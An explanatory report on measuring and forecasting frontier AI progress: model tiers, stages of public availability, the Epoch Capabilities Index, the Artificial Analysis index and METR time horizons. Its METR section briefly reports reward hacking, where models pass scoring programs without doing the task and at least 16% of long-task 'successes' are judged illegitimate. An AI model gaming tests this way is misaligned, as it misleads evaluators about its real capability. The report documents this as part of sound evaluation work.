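# How fast frontier AI advances and reaches the public, and how to forecast it

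## What counts as the frontier and as public availability

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability measured at the time. In December 2026 the leading ones come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). People who ask how fast AI is moving usually mean how quickly these models improve. How soon anyone outside the companies can use them is a separate question, whose answer can vary by months depending on what counts as "available".

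### The basic vocabulary

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input (a question, a file of code) into an output. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and companies bill heavy users by the million tokens. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in this process. It is a rough guide to how much went into a model and a less reliable guide to how good the model is.

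A reasoning model has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action, sometimes for days.

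A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known solutions or a scoring rule. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* points out that the strongest models can now solve almost every question on some benchmarks. This is usually called saturation, and once it happens, the scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

Most current models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on an answer. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists what it cost to have each model draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test the programmer Simon Willison gives every new model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost 11.55 cents at "high" effort, 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max". The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost 13.69 cents at max, more than Astra at high. A benchmark score therefore applies to a model at a particular effort setting, and companies mostly advertise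 scores from the highest one. The comparison table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, uses each model's top effort unless it notes otherwise, while the default for Claude Opus 5.5 is medium. A customer who keeps the default settings probably gets somewhat weaker performance than the table suggests.

### Tiers and versions

Each developer sells several models at once, in size and price classes called tiers. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends its top model for demanding reasoning and long agent work, Opus for most other workloads, and Haiku for fast, high-volume jobs such as sorting and routing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly distinguishes Astra, for the hardest projects, from Sol, for everyday work. The table lists prices for input tokens. Output tokens generally cost five times as much.

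| Developer | Tier | Model | Input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos class | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 |
| Anthropic | Opus | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 |
| Anthropic | Haiku | Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 |
| OpenAI | Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |
| OpenAI | Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 |
| OpenAI | Luna | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 |
| Google | Carbon | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 from 1 December |
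| Google | Neon | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 |
| Google | Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 until 31 December |

OpenAI also has a Terra tier, whose latest model is GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) counts that model among the company's efforts to sell near-flagship ability cheaply. Google's names are harder to read as tiers. According to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), Gemini 4 Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app, which changed the element in the name but kept the version number.

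A new version within a tier replaces a model with one of roughly the same size and price, as when Opus 5 followed Opus 4.8. A new top tier adds a larger, more expensive model above everything the company sold before. Both can raise the frontier, but they mean different things for a forecast. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026 and scored 157.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates by combining results from many benchmarks. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, from a new top tier, which scored 162.5. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so that difference is worth about four months of progress. But Anthropic had started selling a larger model to the public at a higher price, so the difference doesn't show that it made four months of progress in twelve days.

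Two other scores in the same data make Fable 5's advance look even smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April, so Fable 5 moved the industry's frontier by less than a point. Opus 5, an ordinary new version in the lower tier, scored 161.6 on 24 July, 45 days after Fable 5, and the difference between their scores is well within the margin of error.

The results for OpenAI's new top tier were even less clear. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave both models an overall score of 61 in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But Astra scored 166 on the ECI and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The next version in the tier, GPT-6.2 Astra, was a clearer gain. It scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis'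 index for 20% less money, though its score on the company's index for coding agents did not improve.

Benchmarks may understate the capabilities of the top tiers. Anthropic says that larger models such as Fable tend to have more "wisdom, creativity, and writing skills" than Opus models with similar scores. Anthropic is describing its most expensive product, so the claim deserves some skepticism, but it is plausible because a saturated test would not detect this kind of difference.

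### The stages of availability

A model can pass through six stages on its way to the public.

1. Trained: the weights exist, and perhaps only the team that made them has tried them.
2. Internally deployed: the developer's own staff and systems use the model for real work.
3. Limited release: selected outside organisations get access.
4. Public release at a high price: anyone who signs up or pays can use it, with or without restrictions on some topics.
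5. Cheap or free access: the price stops being much of an obstacle.
6. Downloadable weights: anyone can fetch the parameters and run the model on their own machines, which makes it an open-weight model. The developer can't take this step back.

Few frontier models go through all six stages. Usually a later, smaller model with the same ability reaches the cheap and downloadable stages, while the original stays expensive until its developer retires it.

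The date on which Gemini 4 Carbon became publicly available depends on which stage of its release is counted. Google announced it in late October 2026 and first gave it to selected cybersecurity defenders through a gated programme, Fairwind. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Consumers needed Google's AI Ultra subscription, and *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) lists the cheaper of its two plans at $99.99 a month. Franzen describes the model as available "for most of us to use", which is an overstatement at that price. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that people using Carbon in Google Search must also have a personal account, be at least 18 and live in a supported country, and that daily limits apply.

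On 5 November, a bank's security team inside Fairwind could use Carbon, but a programmer with a credit card could not. The programmer could use it five days later, when a student on a free account still could not. From here on, this report uses "public release" to mean the fourth stage, which dates Carbon's release to 10 November. For someone studying the effect of AI on schools, the fifth stage would be a better choice.

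Anthropic's top tier poses a different problem because one underlying model is at two stages at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When the safeguards flag a question to Fable, an older Opus model typically answers instead. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June, it reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback. The public therefore has the frontier model for most purposes, but not for hacking and some biology. The cybersecurity scores in the announcement's comparison table are for Mythos 5.2, which most readers of that page can't use.

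A model can also be labeled open-weight, the last stage, before its weights are released. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as the top open-weight model, but noted that its weights were not out yet. Until they are, nobody can download the model, so a careful count would leave it at an earlier stage.

### Release lag and capability lag

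Writers often confuse two common measures of delay. Release lag is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its public release. Capability lag is the time between when any model first reaches a given score and when a model of a stated kind (public, open-weight or cheap) first does. The two models used to measure capability lag may be different and come from different companies.

Suppose a company starts using model A in-house on 1 March and selling it on 1 April. The release lag for A is one month. Suppose the company has also had a stronger model, B, since 1 January but keeps it in-house, and no public model from any company matches B until 1 September. The capability lag at B's score is eight months, regardless of how quickly the company released A.

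In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Acharya and Delaney point out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it already had a model that was stronger at mathematics and would stay unreleased for months. That model had performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. They also say that companies increasingly keep systems "considerably ahead" of public ones. The example is solid, but the general claim is harder to check because outsiders can't benchmark models they can't access.

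The public capability lag can also be shorter than the release lag, and it is the one that matters to most users. If a company withholds a model for six months but a rival releases an equally good one after two months, the release lag is six months and the public capability lag is two.

Both measures are biased downward. Average release lag leaves out models that companies never released, because they have no release date. Capability lag is measured from the first model known to have reached a score, so if an unreported model reached that score earlier, the true lag is longer than the published one.

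### The frontier in early December 2026

By most accounts, the two strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as September's GPT-6 Astra, but cost roughly 15% as much per task. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, promising "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). A day later, Constantin ranked Neon third, where Carbon had just been.

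The leader on this list changes quickly. Opus 5.5 led with 58 points on 27 October, Carbon took first place on its debut, and Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon by 10 November. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in September but 57 in October, after Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests with harder or more private ones, so scores from before and after that revision aren't directly comparable.

Three organisations publish useful rankings of AI models, and the rankings disagree. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its two leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also lead Epoch AI's ECI. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on Epoch's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 tasks from fields where it expects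 AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on these tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

Rankings often disagree about which model is best. In September, Artificial Analysis placed Claude Fable 5.1 five points above GPT-6 Astra, but it was two points below on the ECI. Anthropic's own table for Fable 5.2 shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on one test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%. It is therefore safer to describe the frontier as a group of leading models than as a single best model.

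Developers also have restricted models above the public ones. Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved organisations, and Google still offers Fairwind members a cybersecurity version of Carbon with fewer guardrails. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it would limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

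The rankings don't cover models that companies use only in-house, so the frontier is at least as advanced as the best public models and may be further ahead. Anthropic says that before Fable 5.2 was released, the model had helped its engineers through software migrations that were otherwise infeasible and had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic published these examples on 9 November, and some of the work was very likely under way on 27 October, when the best model on the public leaderboard was Opus 5.5.

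## Measuring the frontier with a combined benchmark score

A single benchmark can track progress only while models get some of its tasks right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of one benchmark that is too hard to distinguish two models and one that is too easy. GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its much weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A five-year graph of one benchmark would therefore run flat, climb steeply and go flat again, even if the models had improved at a constant rate.

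Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one scale, and the ECI is Epoch AI's regularly updated version of it. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded their paper and supplied two of its five authors.

### The formula

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. The formula is:

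expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0% and 100%. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. As the benchmark saturates, the next two units together add only ten percentage points.

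Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. For a model at 162, roughly the level of Claude Fable 5, the formula gives 79% on WeirdML and 97% on ARC-AGI. Five more ECI points would add six percentage points to the WeirdML score and two to the ARC-AGI score, so ARC-AGI is of little further use for measuring the frontier.

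Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. Model B is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark. B is therefore two units more capable than A and four units above the easy benchmark, even though it was never tested on it.

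### From raw scores to a trend line

Ho and colleagues began with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three or fewer results. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. Epoch ran some of the tests itself, in a consistent way, and the remaining scores came from outside sources.

Ho and colleagues then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty on extreme values. The fit takes a computer a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces later models to score higher.

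The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the paper's units is therefore worth about 24 ECI points, and its estimate of frontier progress, 0.55 units a year, is about 13 ECI points a year.

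To estimate the uncertainty in its September 2026 trend, Epoch used a bootstrap, drawing 500 new datasets at random from the original one, with repeats, and refitting everything each time. A score that moves a lot between refits depends heavily on a few results. Epoch has since changed to a Bayesian fit, which directly produces a range of plausible values for each model. It now also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near the extremes carry little information.

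Epoch estimates the trend by fitting a straight line through only the models that had the highest score when they were released. Including every release would mix in small, cheap models that weren't designed to be the most capable.

### Fourteen points a year

In September, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that led their group on release. The reasoning line covers 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises 14 points a year. The non-reasoning line covers 10 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year.

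In the values Epoch publishes for the two lines, the reasoning line rises from 137.30 on 12 September 2024 to 161.95 on 9 June 2026. That is 24.65 points in 635 days, or 14.2 points a year. The non-reasoning line rises 12.45 points in 711 days, or 6.4 points a year. Using only the scores of o1-mini and Fable 5 would give 14.9 points a year for the reasoning models, because o1-mini was a little below the line and Fable 5 a little above it. A line through all 13 reasoning models depends less on those two scores. Epoch also extends the reasoning line to January 2027, where it reaches about 170.

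An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. These rates differ from those in the September analysis mainly because Epoch fitted the trend lines differently. The earlier analysis used a single series, the best model of any kind at each date, and estimated from the data when the slope changed. It also started in December 2021, so it included the steep climb from DeepMind's Gopher, at 104, to GPT-4, at 126, in 15 months. The September analysis starts at GPT-4, after that climb, which probably explains why its rate for the first period is 6 points a year rather than 8.

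The later rate differs because of the gap between the non-reasoning line, which stood at 132.6 on 12 September 2024, and the reasoning line, which stood at 137.3. That gap of nearly five points makes the slope of a single unbroken series steeper, but it doesn't affect the slopes of two separate lines, which can start at different heights. The two estimates are still compatible, since the earlier analysis put the later rate between 13 and 18 points a year with 90% confidence.

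### The Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler, with four equally weighted fields. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in July 2026 it combined nine tests, all meant to reflect economically useful work. This year's tests include Terminal-Bench, where the model works at a command line, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Epoch's collection is much larger, and Ho and colleagues say theirs probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

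The two indexes ranked the frontier models differently last summer. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model and gave Anthropic the top two places. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Fable 5, and three OpenAI models were ahead of Anthropic's next best, Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index but slightly lower on the ECI. Points on the two indexes aren't equivalent, so only the rankings can be compared.

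The Artificial Analysis index is also harder to use for long trends. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, but Opus 5 ranked above it in July with 61, presumably because the company had changed the tests in between. Scores from before and after such a change can't be compared directly. Epoch can add a hard new benchmark to the ECI and keep the old scores, because some models have been tested on both the new and old benchmarks, which links the results. Someone choosing a model for office work this month might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index, but the ECI is better for measuring progress over several years.

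### Neighbouring models and missing scores

The ECI can't reliably rank models that came out close together. These scores are from the September data:

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
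| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |

The first four intervals overlap almost entirely. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani correctly reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 and taken first place, but a one-point lead is very weak evidence that Fable 5 was the better model. GPT-5.2 Pro, six months older, is clearly behind. The intervals extend about three points either way, which is under three months of progress at the current rate, so the index is much better at comparing models released half a year apart than models released within a few months of each other.

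Uncertainty also grows with distance from the two fixed models. GPT-5.1 scored close to GPT-5, and its interval is just over two points wide, while Fable 5's is more than six. The frontier is now well above 150, so its scores are less certain than those of the models that led in 2025. Scores also change after release because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others.

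When a model is missing benchmark results, its score often has a wide or lopsided interval. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, has a score of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, probably because some of its results are missing. A developer can also create gaps by publishing only its best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards, which report them whether or not the model did well.

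Testers sometimes decline to run a benchmark. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, didn't give Fable 5 its verified tests because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the private questions. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' evaluation to the older Opus 4.8, so the published score belonged to a combination of two models. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted Opus 4.8's answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures.

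The overall trend is less sensitive to missing tests than the individual scores are. Ho and colleagues repeated their estimate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the trials gave a rate between 0.43 and 0.64. Ho and colleagues think the difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat overestimated, because few models do well on them yet and most of the scores sit on the flat bottom of the curve.

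A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than expected from its capability score, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did well there. But models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. The correlation across categories would be much lower if ability in mathematics had little to do with ability in coding.

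### Training for the test, and paying for a better score

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks, without making the model much better at anything else. To check for this, Ho and colleagues divided recent benchmarks into those for which at least one major developer had published a score and those for which none had. Models looked more capable on the first group, as they would if developers were training for the benchmarks they report. The difference was 0.12 units, which is about three ECI points or two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large, so the result wasn't statistically significant.

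The comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a moderate effect, so I would not conclude that scores are free of inflation. But inflation would make the trend too steep only if it grew over time. If every frontier model scored three points too high, the line would be three points too high with the same slope. If the inflation had grown from zero to three points between o1-mini and Fable 5, it would account for less than two of the 14 points a year. Inflation is more likely to distort comparisons between groups of models. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

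Effort settings have a similar effect, because Ho and colleagues kept the best result when a model had been tested at several settings. A capability score therefore describes a model running at close to its highest cost. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at max effort and $2.72 at the setting below. At that lower setting it still scored 65 and beat Opus 5 at max.

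Epoch's data allow a rough estimate of how much extra spending adds to the trend. Five of the 13 models on the reasoning line are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation per answer than the ordinary versions. The Pro advantage grew from half a point in 2025 (o3-pro over o3) to three points by April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro over GPT-5.5). Replacing the five Pro models with the best remaining models and refitting the line lowers the trend from 14.2 points a year to 13.2. The true effect is probably larger, because the ordinary versions may also be using more computation than they used to.

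### Whether the points are equal units

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as a rise from 100 to 110. The most serious objection to the index is that benchmark results can't establish that the scale is linear. They are good evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the difference depends on the curve the researchers chose.

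On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve places models that score 50%, 73% and 88% one unit of capability apart. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the second gap would be about two-thirds of the first. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, predicted scores left out of the fit about as well as the logistic curve. The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results would show the order of the models but very little about the distances between them.

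This matters for the comparison between 14 and 6 points a year. The non-reasoning line runs from about 123 to 136 and the reasoning line from 137 to 162, so they don't overlap. The claim that reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast therefore depends on a point at 130 representing as much improvement as a point at 155. Part of the apparent speed-up could also come from changes in the tests. Designers write tests that separate the models of the day, and many of the newer ones cover mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

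One reply is that the scores predict something outside the index. Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons, the length of task (measured in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. That is good evidence that the index measures something real, but it doesn't settle which units to measure progress in. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean exponential growth in the time horizon, by about sevenfold every year. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index.

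I think a better reply is that many uses of the index don't need equal units. Capability lag depends only on the dates when two models reached the same score, and stretching the scale doesn't change those dates. The first reasoning model to lead the index, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024. No non-reasoning model matched it until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five and a half months later, and the delay would be the same on any scale that kept the models in order. The objection weakens claims that progress is "twice as fast" or that a model is "10% more capable" much more than it weakens a claim that one group of models is five months behind another.

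## Measuring the frontier by the length and realism of tasks

An ECI score means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, instead measures models by how long tasks take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. On tasks it completes, a model is typically several times faster than the expert.

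### From human timings to a horizon

METR first times how long people take to complete its tasks. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it estimates the length.

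METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and passes their results back to it. After adjusting this set-up on a small group of tasks, METR runs the model six times on each task in a larger group, for a total of about a thousand runs. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, where a model earns a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

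METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. It has the same S shape as the curve behind the ECI, but here it falls as tasks get longer, and it uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(slope × (log₂ task length − log₂ 50% horizon)))

Two points are enough to work out such a curve. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of February and March 2026 at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Halving the task length three times, from 12 hours to an hour and a half, therefore raises the odds of success from even to 4 to 1. Each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.59, so the slope is 0.46, the natural log of 1.59.

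| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 45 minutes | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 1.5 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 hours | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| 6 hours | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.63 to 1 | 39% |

On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about 44 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

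The smooth curve is slightly misleading about how models fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore partly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly luck on a given attempt.

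### Doubling times and yearly growth

METR published its first trend in March 2025, finding that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell to 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161).

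A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. For a doubling time of 131 days, that is 2^2.79, or about 6.9.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original set | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

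Small differences in doubling time become large differences in annual growth. The interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to growth of about elevenfold to about fivefold a year. The 89-day figure is even less certain, since it covers a shorter period with fewer models, and METR gives no interval for it.

The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 mostly because the tasks changed, since the two fits use largely the same models. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the new set an improvement overall. Even so, another set of tasks could give a noticeably different doubling time.

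Uncertainty in the human timings affects the horizons much more than it affects their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Taking account of experts who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, but only METR has the data to check this.

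Hours, like ECI points, are not equal units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The frontier crossed this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour in early 2025. That could explain some of the fast growth in fits that start in 2023 or 2024. It can't explain the growth from one hour to 12, because Fithian found that above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time.

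### The 16-hour ceiling

METR can place the 50% point accurately only if it has enough tasks on both sides of it, and it has always had too few long ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) warned readers to take its error bars literally. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was then four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the interval by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the others.

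A few weeks later, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and the estimate fell to 12 hours. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less, because results near the ceiling depend more on choices in the analysis. The interval for the corrected Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

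In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it measured at "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The interval starts below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, so the measurement is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, though other tests may show it. The measurement is much stronger evidence that the frontier had moved beyond one working day.

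Metavert reports that, on tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If reviewers miss such runs, the errors raise the curve where there is the least data to offset them.

METR later listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. The ceiling may not be the reason, since METR has limited staff and has never promised to test every model. But the missing estimates matter to anyone extending the trend. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the best model in early December would have a horizon of about 60 hours, and METR couldn't have confirmed or refuted that with the 2026 tasks.

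METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new tests of public models on work related to AI research. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

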